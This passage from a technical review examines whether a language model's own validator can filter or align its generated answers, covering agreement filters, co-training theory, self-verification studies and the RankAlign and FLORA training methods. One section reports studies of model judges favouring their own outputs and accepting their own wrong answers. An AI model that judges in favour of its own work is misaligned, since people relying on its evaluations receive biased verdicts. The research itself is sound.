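| 95% | 48 | 38 | 86 | about 56% |

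When $f$ is 30%, the filter raises accuracy by 20 points. At 80%, it shrinks the dataset without changing accuracy, and at 95% it lowers accuracy. The agreement rate rises from 60% to 86% as $f$ goes from 30% to 95%, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that the filter works.

The same result is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{wrong answers kept}} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{h}{f}.$$

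Keeping only the answers the validator accepts multiplies the generator's odds of being right by $h/f$, where $h$ is the share of right answers the validator accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The filter therefore helps exactly when $h$ exceeds $f$, even if the validator rejects most right answers. For example, suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the validator accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It keeps only 14 answers, but 12 of them are right.

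The gap between validator and generator accuracy is a poor guide to whether agreement shows that an answer is right. For models that check their own output, Davidson and colleagues measure both accuracies on the same answers, subtract the generator's from the validator's, and treat the difference as the improvement from checking. But when the generator is usually wrong, a validator that rejects most answers at random still produces a large gap, even though keeping only the answers it accepts doesn't raise accuracy. The gap can also be negative when filtering helps. If the generator is right 90% of the time and the validator accepts 80% of right answers ($h$) and 30% of wrong ones ($f$), the gap is −11 points, yet filtering raises accuracy from 90% to 96%.

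### Why a model may accept its own mistakes

When one model both generates and validates answers, $f$ can be high because the same falsehood can produce both the answer and the verdict. If the training text often names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model may write "Sydney" and then accept it, so the verdict adds no evidence that the answer is right. Outdated facts pose a similar risk. Davidson and colleagues found that models still accepted an old answer after training on its replacement, so a model that occasionally wrote the old answer would probably accept it too.

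Solving a question twice can catch a slip, because the slip may not happen again. Suppose the validator solves the question again and accepts the answer if the two results match. Suppose also that each attempt independently has a 60% chance of being right. If wrong attempts are spread evenly over ten different answers, a matching answer is right 96% of the time. If every wrong attempt gives the same answer, a matching answer is right only 69% of the time.

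Even different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Some wrong options are presumably more tempting than others, but shared mistakes weaken a filter that relies on agreement, whatever their cause.

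The overlap was larger still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. (Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, since weaker models can outvote a better one even when their errors are unrelated.)

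If separately trained models overlap this much, a model and its own validator probably do too.

### What co-training theory assumes

The theory of co-training gives precise conditions under which agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) assumed that each classifier's view of an example, such as the text of a web page or the text of the links to it, is enough to determine the right label. For their main theorem, they also assumed that the views are independent given the label. Under this assumption, if a page is known to belong to a professor, for example, the words in the links don't help predict the words on the page.

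Under these assumptions, they proved that unlabelled examples alone can raise a weak initial predictor to any desired accuracy, as long as the classifiers can learn from labels with random errors. The initial predictor's positive predictions only have to be right more often than the base rate. A validator meets this condition exactly when $h$ exceeds $f$.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, used the independence assumption to bound the error directly from the agreement rate. If the views are independent given the truth, any information the two classifiers share must come through the truth, so classifiers with varied predictions can't agree often unless both track it. In a simple case, there are two possible labels and the classifiers have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, both at most one half whichever label is right. Their disagreement rate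 is

$$e_1(1-e_2) + (1-e_1)e_2 = e_1 + e_2(1-2e_1) \ge e_1,$$

and by symmetry it is also at least $e_2$. Two classifiers that disagree on 2% of examples are therefore each wrong on at most 2%. The full theorem also covers more than two labels, classifiers that sometimes abstain, and the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample.

Even with independent views, two classifiers can agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if both call every example positive or both swap the labels. The 2001 theorem excludes constant predictions but not swapped labels, so Dasgupta and colleagues use a small number of labelled examples to find out which label is which.

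The independence condition fails for a generator and validator, because whatever made the model choose a wrong answer can also make it accept that answer. Blum and Mitchell point out that unlabelled data may be useless when the two views are identical, and a generator and validator come close to that case when the same falsehood determines both outputs. They can then agree on every answer, whatever the error rate. The other assumption also fails for facts the model never learned, because neither prompt is enough to determine the right answer.

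Dasgupta and colleagues concede that independence is at best approximately true even in ordinary co-training. Later theoretical results assume less than full independence, but they still require that the classifiers not succeed and fail on all the same examples. An agreement filter may still work, but the theory doesn't guarantee it, and finding out whether $h$ exceeds $f$ requires experiments.

### Better answers or easier questions?

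Early results were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks, then measured the probability each model gave to its own answer being true. Answers with a probability above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. In the filter formula, this means $h$ was well above $f$.

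Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question helped more with short answers than with long ones. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to classify, which suggests that a model's own mistakes are among the harder ones for it to detect.

There is a catch in pooling the questions like this. Suppose that half of 100 questions are easy and half are hard, and that the validator can't tell right answers from wrong ones on either kind:

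| Questions | Generator right | Validator accepts, right or wrong | Kept | Right among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 90% | 80% | 40 | 36 |
| 50 hard | 30% | 40% | 20 | 6 |
| All 100 | 60% | 60% | 60 | 42 |

Filtering raises the share of right answers from 60% to 70%, and over all the questions $h$ is 70% and $f$ is 45%. The improvement comes only from shifting the data towards questions on which the model rarely disagrees with itself. Within each kind of question, the filter is no more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one. Training on such data gives the generator little help in choosing between two answers to the same question, and the hard questions, where it had most to learn, shrink from half the data to a third.

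To rule this out, a test has to compare answers to the same question. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models write several answers to each question and then choose the best. The researchers compared the chosen answer with one picked at random from the same set. In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's choice was not significantly better. Llama-2-70B was one of the two exceptions, improving its accuracy on trivia from 53.2% to 56.4%, while Llama-2-7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. At the 5% significance level, 56 tests would produce two or three apparent successes by chance.

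That doesn't show that the true gain was zero, since a test can miss a small effect, and choosing among answers can't help when they are all right or all wrong. Still, the result is much less encouraging than the one from 2022. Pooling may explain part of the difference, because a validator that recognises easy questions would do well in Kadavath and colleagues' comparison but gain nothing in this one.

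### When the filter gains anything

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of filtering more directly in *Mind the Gap*. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model check each one, and compared accuracy before and after filtering, without any training. They call the difference the "generation-verification gap", but this report calls it the "filter gain" because their phrase already has other meanings. They note that the gain is certain to be positive if, on every question, the validator's scores correlate positively with correctness. For a yes-or-no validator, this is the earlier condition that $h$ exceeds $f$, applied to each question separately.

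The filter gain depended heavily on the task. On grade-school mathematics, medium and large models gained when they wrote out their reasoning before judging, while the smallest models gained almost nothing. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gain stayed below one point for every size of Qwen-2, although the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so checking adds almost no information. Davidson and colleagues discuss the same result as a missing accuracy gap, but the accuracy gap can be any size when the filter gain is zero.

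A model can be unable to check answers even when the task is easy to check in principle. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than solving one, yet on small puzzles only the largest models gained from filtering. Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2-72B's solutions from about 9% to 26% but did not improve the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version.

With the validator fixed, the filter gain also shrank as the generator improved, because the generator's remaining mistakes were harder to detect. When filtering and training were repeated on grade-school mathematics, the gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The chance of finding at least one right answer among many samples also fell, possibly because the validator failed to recognise rare right answers and the model settled on common wrong ones.

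Combining different checks worked better than using one alone. For Qwen-2-1.5B, filtering by the probability of "Correct" gained 5.3 points, and filtering by a written score from 1 to 10 gained 2.8. Keeping only answers that passed both filters gained 7.7. The outputs of different checks were generally only weakly correlated, so using two provides a little of the independence between views that co-training needs.

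### Stronger models as their own validators

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 37 models and nine tasks. Their "verifier gain" is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy, which is what the filter formula gives. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from a different model family. More accurate models didn't gain more from checking themselves, partly because they accepted more of their own wrong answers. Validators also accepted more of another model's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

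Self-checking brought almost no gain for the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If the reasoning models do check as they answer, any mistakes left in the final answer are ones the first check missed, and a second check by the same model would tend to miss them too. This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is a comparison between model families that differ in many other ways.

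Lee and Liang nevertheless got better results by training Qwen3 models on solutions that the models themselves had accepted. One likely reason is that they kept only solutions that the model accepted on every repeated check. If the model accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones on each check, and the checks are independent, five checks pass 59% of the right answers but only 8% of the wrong ones. The ratio $h/f$ rises from 1.5 to about 7.6. But repeated checks can't remove wrong answers that the model accepts every time.

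$f$ also does not necessarily fall as a model gets better at answering. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and then had them judge another model's solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy as a judge rose from 64% to 69%, but the 3-billion model's fell from 60% to 55%, and the smallest model's stayed below 50%. In their tests, training a model to solve problems also brought no corresponding improvement in how well it judged its own solutions.

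A high $f$ can look like favouritism, and several studies have reported that models acting as judges prefer their own output. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer over another model's right one because it can't tell which is right. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge's uncertainty on questions it had answered wrongly accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments, and only about half of the reported effects remained statistically significant.

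Some favouritism remained. On open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B gave its own inferior answers 23 points more support than it gave other models' inferior answers. In a reading test, however, Llama-3.1-8B slightly preferred other models' wrong answers. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) covers a related case, in which a model has to accept or refuse a correction that a program has verified. It found little or no sign, in four models, that a model resisted corrections more when the draft was its own.

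A validator's ignorance harms the agreement filter as much as favouritism does, because either one raises $f$. Hiding who wrote an answer might reduce favouritism, but it can't help a validator that lacks the knowledge to judge the answer.

### Trivia, arithmetic and uneven strengths

In Li and colleagues' trivia training data, answers from pairs that agreed scored 10% higher on exact match (the share of answers identical to the dataset's) than answers from pairs that disagreed. They present this as evidence that the filter selects better data. The result supports that, but the effect on the data was small. Before training, the pairs agreed 79.9% of the time and the generator was right 66.3% of the time. If those figures apply to the data they checked and the 10% means percentage points, about 68.3% of the kept answers were right, only two points more than with no filter.

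The same figures imply that the validator agreed with about 82% of the generator's right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. Some of that gap may come from easier questions. The gap is small, so it isn't surprising that the generator trained with the filter did no better on trivia than one trained without it.

Agreement was a much better sign of a right answer in arithmetic, where about five in six of the kept answers were right, compared with two in three of the generator's answers in the accuracy test. Sums can go wrong in many ways, so getting the same result from the validator's own calculation is good evidence that the answer is right. Agreement can be weaker evidence in trivia, because a model may repeat the same wrong answer.

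Li and colleagues explain the trivia result by saying that one side was much stronger and only the weaker one improved. The generator scored 66.3% and the validator 65.4%, but the validator had two options and would have scored 50% by guessing, while a generator that guessed would have scored almost nothing, so the similar scores don't rule out a large gap in strength. In the extreme case, the validator picks at random between the generator's answer and a wrong alternative. The kept answers are then exactly as accurate as the generator's answers were before filtering, so the generator gains nothing, but the validator trains on verdicts that are right 66% of the time instead of 50% or less.

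If the generator and validator have complementary strengths, each tends to be right where the other is wrong, and answers they agree on are more likely to be right than those of either alone. Li and colleagues give arithmetic, prompt prioritization and harmful questions as examples, because both the generator and validator improved on them. But they seem to infer the complementary strengths from those improvements, and they don't report how often the two were wrong on the same items, which would test the explanation directly.

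## Should the two sides agree in degree, and which should move?

The agreement filter checks only the answers the generator wrote. If the generator gives "helium" as an example of a noble gas and the validator accepts it, the pair enters the training data, regardless of how the validator rates xenon or hydrogen.

In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues objected that this is too narrow. People often use language models to judge text from other sources, so a validator has to handle answers that its own generator would rarely write. A yes-or-no rule also doesn't settle which answers the validator should accept when the generator divides its probability among several. Their solution is to match degrees of confidence, so that the more probable an answer is for the generator, the more probable "Yes" is for the validator.

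### A loss that compares two pairs

It is hard to say exactly how probable "Yes" should be when a prompt asks whether poodles are mammals, so RankAlign trains on order alone. It takes two question–answer pairs, usually from different questions, and finds the one whose answer has the higher generator probability. Suppose that "fruit" has a probability of 60% after "Olives are a kind of", and "mammal" has 1% after "Poodles are a kind of". The olive pair is then the winner, $w$, and the poodle pair is the loser, $l$. Training makes the validator's "Yes" more probable for the winner than for the loser by minimising

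$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid V_w) - \log p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid V_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Here $V_w$ and $V_l$ are the two validator prompts, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences. With $\beta = 1$ and "Yes" probabilities of $a$ for the winner and $b$ for the loser, the loss for one pair is $-\log\frac{a}{a+b}$. If $a$ is 40% and $b$ is 80%, the loss is 1.10. Swapping them lowers it to 0.41.

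When two answers are almost equally probable, their order means little. RankAlign therefore uses only pairs whose generator log-probabilities differ by at least 2.5, so that one answer is at least 12 times as probable as the other. In preliminary runs with Gemma-2-2B, removing this threshold lowered both correlation and accuracy.

The loss uses no correctness labels. It resembles direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train models on human preferences, except that RankAlign compares the same answer, "Yes", after two different prompts instead of comparing two answers to one prompt.

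Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse. In that version, the validator's probability of "Yes" sets the order, and training widens the difference

$$\log p_\theta(A_w \mid G_w) - \log p_\theta(A_l \mid G_l),$$

where $G$ is a generator prompt and $A$ the candidate answer to it. The margin was usually 0.15, far smaller than in the main version.

### Gains in correlation and losses elsewhere

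The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, with the generator's mean reciprocal rank in the right-hand columns. This is the average score of the right answers, where an answer scores 100 if it is the generator's most probable continuation, 50 if it is the second and 10 if it is the tenth.

| Task | Correlation before | RankAlign | Reverse | Reciprocal rank before | RankAlign | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
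| Category questions (hypernymy) | 0.764 | 0.942 | 0.871 | 19.4 | 22.1 | 43.1 |
| Synonyms | 0.584 | 0.766 | 0.471 | 17.9 | 0.02 | 19.2 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.061 | 0.600 | 0.113 | 79.0 | 52.9 | 68.8 |
| TriviaQA | 0.194 | 0.568 | 0.299 | 52.8 | 9.6 | 17.0 |

On category questions, RankAlign worked nearly as intended. The correlation also rose among the right answers alone, from 0.55 to 0.88, and among the wrong ones, from 0.45 to 0.89, so the gain wasn't just a by-product of better accuracy. The generator's performance stayed about the same, and the validator's AUROC fell only from 97.0% to 93.5%.

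On TriviaQA, however, the correlation nearly tripled while the share of right answers among the generator's 100 most probable tokens fell from 88.6% to 44.5%, and the validator's recall (the share of right answers it accepts) fell from 63.7% to 39.8%. The loss contains only the validator's "Yes", but the generator uses the same weights, so training one can damage the other.

On TriviaQA and the last-word task, the generators of the two Llama models lost little or nothing. Llama-3.2-3B's reciprocal rank rose slightly on TriviaQA, from 47.3 to 47.6. But its validator did much worse than Gemma's, going from accepting every right answer to accepting 5% of them. On synonyms, Llama-3.2-3B's generator also got drastically worse, as Gemma's had. Its score fell from 23.6 to 0.2, and both right and wrong synonyms dropped far down the ranking.

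The form of the loss helps explain the drop in recall. When $\beta = 1$, the loss depends only on the ratio of the two "Yes" probabilities, so 8% and 4% satisfy it as well as 80% and 40% do. Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied the same weakness in DPO in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Under DPO, the preferred answer can become less probable as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became more probable.

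Low recall does less harm if the validator still ranks right answers above wrong ones, because a developer can lower the threshold for acceptance. TriviaQA can't be used to test this, because the dataset has no wrong answers.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested a version of the loss that divides each "Yes" probability by its value in the original model, as DPO does. They call the overall effect neutral to negative, but for Gemma on TriviaQA the change raised the reciprocal rank from 9.6 to 45.4 and also raised the correlation, to 0.675. For Llama-3.2-3B, it lowered the reciprocal rank from 47.6 to 33.2. They don't explain the difference.

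### New words, new prompts and new tasks

RankAlign's gains on categories extended beyond the training vocabulary. Gemma's correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.93 even when the training and test sets shared no objects or category words. It also rose with unfamiliar prompts, though to a lower level. With a validator prompt that began "Deep down in your bones, do you believe", it went from 0.54 to 0.77.

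Transfer between tasks depended on the training task. Training on category questions raised the correlation on synonyms by 0.13 for Gemma and 0.12 for Llama-3.2-3B, and the correlation on TriviaQA by 0.20 for Gemma and 0.12 for Llama. Training on TriviaQA lowered Gemma's correlation by 0.20 on category questions and 0.19 on synonyms. It hardly changed Llama's correlation on category questions but raised it by 0.15 on synonyms.

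Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that trivia is too hard and too varied to change a model systematically. They also suspected that the lack of wrong answers in the trivia data was a reason, but adding wrong answers made little difference.

### The case for the generator as guide

RankAlign raised the correlation more than its reverse did on every task and model. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect this is because the generator's probabilities are better calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% probability are right closer to 70% of the time. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, and a generator prompt uses a model much as pretraining did. They argue that the ability to judge answers comes more from later alignment training, which can harm calibration.

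Later evidence supports part of this argument. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. Base models, even small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many instruction-tuned versions were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning did little harm to calibration, but DPO made it much worse.

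Two more papers report similar damage from tuning. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction tuning raised the average accuracy of six models by 3.7% but also raised their calibration error by 13.1%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. A validator is a poor standard for a generator if its confidence depends on who seems to have written the answer.

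But alignment training can't explain most of the *RankAlign* results, because Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B had not been instruction-tuned. The comparison between the two directions was also uneven, since on TriviaQA Gemma trained on 3,753 pairs in the main version and only 553 in the reverse. And Nakkiran and colleagues found that the total probability of all answers with the same meaning was calibrated, whereas RankAlign ranks particular strings.

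### Right answers in rare words

In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026), Rodriguez and colleagues objected to their own earlier method because of the difference between a meaning and a string. When a question asks what people call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right. A good validator should accept both with high confidence, but a good generator will write "heart attack" far more often. Training the validator to follow the generator's ranking would lower its confidence in the medical term merely because the term is rarer.

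Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, had described the problem for multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, so it can give "whirlpool bath" a lower probability than a worse option that is a more common phrase. They divided the probability of each option by its probability after a neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on the dataset that includes this question. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%.

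*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from other strings can't change a model's choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If the top two options have 50% and 30%, and 15% lies outside the list, the leader stays ahead even if all 15% belongs to the runner-up. This guarantee doesn't hold when ranking many candidates, most of them improbable.

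### The odds of an answer being right

Rodriguez and colleagues modelled an ideal agent to find out how a generator and validator *should* be related. For a question $x$, the agent considers a finite set of possible responses. A list $\mathbf{v}$ records which are valid, with $v_y = 1$ if response $y$ is valid and $v_y = 0$ otherwise. The agent may be unsure which list is correct, so it gives each possible list a probability $p(\mathbf{v})$.

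The validator's probability for $y$ is the total probability of the lists on which $y$ is valid:

$$p_V(y) = \sum_{\mathbf{v}:\,v_y=1} p(\mathbf{v}).$$

To generate an answer, the agent draws a list according to its beliefs and then picks a response that is valid on that list. Let $\pi(y \mid \mathbf{v})$ be the probability of picking $y$. It is 0 whenever $y$ is invalid on the list, so

$$p_G(y) = \sum_{\mathbf{v}:\,v_y=1} p(\mathbf{v})\,\pi(y \mid \mathbf{v}).$$

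If the prompt requests an *incorrect* answer, the agent follows another rule, $\pi'$, which picks only invalid responses:

$$p_{G'}(y) = \sum_{\mathbf{v}:\,v_y=0} p(\mathbf{v})\,\pi'(y \mid \mathbf{v}).$$

Now let $a(y)$ be the average of $\pi(y \mid \mathbf{v})$ over the lists on which $y$ is valid, weighted by their probabilities. An average is a weighted sum divided by the total weight, which here is $p_V(y)$. Therefore

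$$a(y) = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_V(y)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_G(y) = p_V(y)\,a(y).$$

Let $b(y)$ be the corresponding average of $\pi'(y \mid \mathbf{v})$ over the lists on which $y$ is invalid. Their total weight is $1 - p_V(y)$, so

$$p_{G'}(y) = \big(1 - p_V(y)\big)\,b(y).$$

Dividing the first result by the second gives

$$\frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} = \frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)} \cdot \frac{a(y)}{b(y)},$$

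and solving for the validator's odds gives the theorem:

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot r(y), \qquad r(y) = \frac{b(y)}{a(y)}.$$

The proof requires only that the validator is never completely certain and that no denominator is zero. The odds that an answer $y$ is right equal a residual $r$ times the ratio of $y$'s probability under a prompt for a right answer to its probability under a prompt for a wrong one. The residual compares how readily the agent writes $y$ as a wrong answer when it judges $y$ wrong with how readily it writes $y$ as a right answer when it judges $y$ right.

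If a common word is equally common in both roles, $r$ is 1. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that it is close to 1, and their corrected score leaves it out:

$$s(y) = \log p_G(y) - \log p_{G'}(y).$$

For ranking the answers to a single question, the weaker assumption that $r$ is the same for every answer is enough. A constant $r$ shifts all the scores equally, so it changes neither their order nor their correlation with the validator's log-odds. Both can change if $r$ varies between answers, for example because one answer is an especially popular mistake.

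### Hydrogen and oganesson

Suppose that two prompts ask a model for a right and a wrong example of a noble gas. The probabilities here are invented:

| Answer | When asked for a right answer | When asked for a wrong answer | Ratio | Validator's probability if $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 9% |
| Oganesson | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 | 91% |

By raw score, hydrogen is 20 times as probable as oganesson, although hydrogen isn't a noble gas. The corrected scores, −2.3 for hydrogen and +2.3 for oganesson, reverse the order. These numbers would fit an agent that is 91% sure of oganesson but, all else being equal, writes "hydrogen" about 200 times as readily as "oganesson".

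*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) had already compared prompts for right and wrong answers. It divided an answer's probability after "Answer:" by the sum of its probabilities after "Answer:" and "Incorrect Answer:", which ranks answers in the same order as the corrected score. Then, without training the model, it repeatedly adjusted both the generator's and the validator's scores towards each other, with a penalty for moving away from their initial values.

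Without the penalty, the generator and validator could agree perfectly that Barack Obama was born in Nairobi, not Honolulu. The procedure enabled LLaMA-7B to beat LLaMA-65B on several benchmarks.

### How FLORA trains the generator

The 2026 method, FLORA (frequency-corrected learning of ordered rank alignment), makes the generator follow the validator. It takes two answers to the *same* question whose validator scores differ by more than a margin. Let $y^+$ be the answer the validator rates higher and $y^-$ the other. The loss is

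$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big) + \lambda_G\,\mathcal{L}_G + \lambda_V\,\mathcal{L}_V.$$

The first term makes the generator's corrected scores follow the validator's order. $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the negative log-probability of answers labelled as right, and $\mathcal{L}_V$ is the negative log-probability of the true verdict on any labelled answer. $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_V$ weight these two terms. Likelihood terms like $\mathcal{L}_G$ can counteract the fall in the probability of preferred answers that Razin and colleagues described, though in their experiments removing pairs of very similar answers worked better.

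Rodriguez and colleagues tried two frequency corrections. The *wrong-answer correction* follows the theorem and subtracts the log-probability the model gives the answer when prompted for an incorrect one. The *unconditional correction* subtracts the answer's log-probability without any question, which takes less compute and doesn't rely on the model following an unusual instruction.

FLORA can use unlabelled pairs, for which only the first term applies. Labels supply the other two terms and also filter the pairs. FLORA keeps a pair only if $y^+$, when labelled, is right and $y^-$, when labelled, is wrong. This avoids training the generator on the validator's known mistakes. FLORA is therefore partly supervised, unlike the original consistency fine-tuning, and its gains don't all come from agreement.

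### What the correction achieves before training

Simply correcting the scores of untrained models made the generator much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones:

| Task and model | AUROC, raw | Unconditional | Wrong-answer | Correlation, raw | Unconditional | Wrong-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 57.5 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Python, Gemma-4-31B | 65.7 | 72.9 | 71.1 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
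| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 66.9 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

On instructions, the raw scores were little better than guessing, and the unconditional correction raised the AUROC by 23.5 points.

On Python, which uses the HumanEval programming problems, the unconditional correction lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, although the paper states that both corrections improved both measures on every task. This also affects the reported effect of training, because the paper uses 0.22 as the untrained model's score. The wrong-answer correction would have given 0.39.

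### What training adds

The next table shows the generator's AUROC after training. "RankAlign" is the researchers' reimplementation of the earlier ranking loss, without a frequency correction or likelihood terms.

| Task and model | Untrained, corrected | RankAlign | FLORA, unconditional | FLORA, wrong-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 78.2 | 74.9 | 85.1 | 60.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 | 75.4 | 79.6 | 66.0 |
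| Python, Gemma-4-31B | 72.9 | 86.9 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Python, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 88.9 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 81.2 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 92.3 |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 88.2 |

For Gemma-2-9B on instructions, training added 6.9 points to the corrected baseline of 78.2%. The earlier table gives 81.0% for the same untrained model and correction. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the earlier figure's smaller standard error suggests that it came from a larger set of prompts. The better of the two FLORA versions had the highest AUROC in four of the six cases and tied with RankAlign in a fifth. In the sixth, Qwen on Python, RankAlign did better, and ordinary supervised training did better still, at 94.1%.

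FLORA's largest advantages were in correlation. For Gemma-2-9B on instructions, the correlation rose from 0.36 before training to 0.63. For Gemma-4-31B on Python, it reached 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. RankAlign had a slightly higher correlation in the other three cases outside instructions.

The choice of correction matters a great deal. On instructions, training with the wrong-answer correction left Gemma-2-9B's generator 17 points below the untrained model. But on Python, the same correction gave Gemma-4-31B its best result. A developer would need labelled answers to find out which correction to use.

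In a further test, the researchers removed the frequency correction from training but kept it for scoring. On instructions, the AUROC was 78.5%, almost the same as without training, but the correlation rose from 0.36 to 0.61. The generator followed the validator much more closely but was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The Python results may have a flaw. To make correct solutions improbable, the researchers changed the variable names in all of them to capital letters. If the wrong solutions kept their ordinary names, as the paper's example suggests, a model could learn to rank solutions by capitalisation alone. That might explain Qwen's large gain from supervised training.

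*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* gives another reason to take this possibility seriously. It compared two nearly identical kinds of reward model (models that score answers) and found that the kind that derives its scores from generation probabilities relies more on superficial token features, and often generalises worse as a result. FLORA trains scores of this kind.

The validators mostly did not lose accuracy. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy as a validator on Python rose from 71.4% to as much as 88.3%, while its accuracy on categories fell by 0.6 to 2.5 points, within the margin of error. Rodriguez and colleagues take this as evidence against the problem that Razin and colleagues found. But FLORA's ranking term acts on the generator, so checking whether right answers became less probable under the ordinary prompt would be a more direct test.

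The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown any improvement in the answer the model would actually give. FLORA ranked fixed sets of answers, many of them written by other models, and improving the order of improbable answers can leave the most probable one unchanged. They also can't measure $r$, even in simple cases, so they base their assumption that it is close to 1 on plausibility and the method's results. The theory treats every answer as either right or wrong, which fits factual questions, such as naming a noble gas, better than open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay.

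### Choosing which side to move

The two papers favour opposite directions, but their results conflict less than that suggests. *RankAlign* judged success mainly by correlation, which rose more when the validator was trained to follow the generator. The 2026 paper aimed to improve the generator and deliberately used tasks on which the validator was stronger. Its RankAlign baseline also seems to have trained the generator to follow the validator, since the paper doesn't list direction among the baseline's differences from FLORA. If so, the 2026 experiments compare two ways of moving the generator and don't test which side should move.

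The 2025 results suggest that the weaker side should move toward the stronger one. On category questions, where the validator's AUROC was 97%, training Gemma's generator to follow the validator more than doubled the reciprocal rank of right answers, from 19.4 to 43.1. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figure rose from 9.7 to 49.6. On TriviaQA, the same training cut Gemma's reciprocal rank from 52.8 to 17.0 and Llama-3.2-3B's from 47.3 to 20.2. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that the best direction may depend on which side is more accurate and on what the model is for. For facts, Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to check answers before they can give them, which supports moving the generator toward the validator, at least while a fact is only partly learned.

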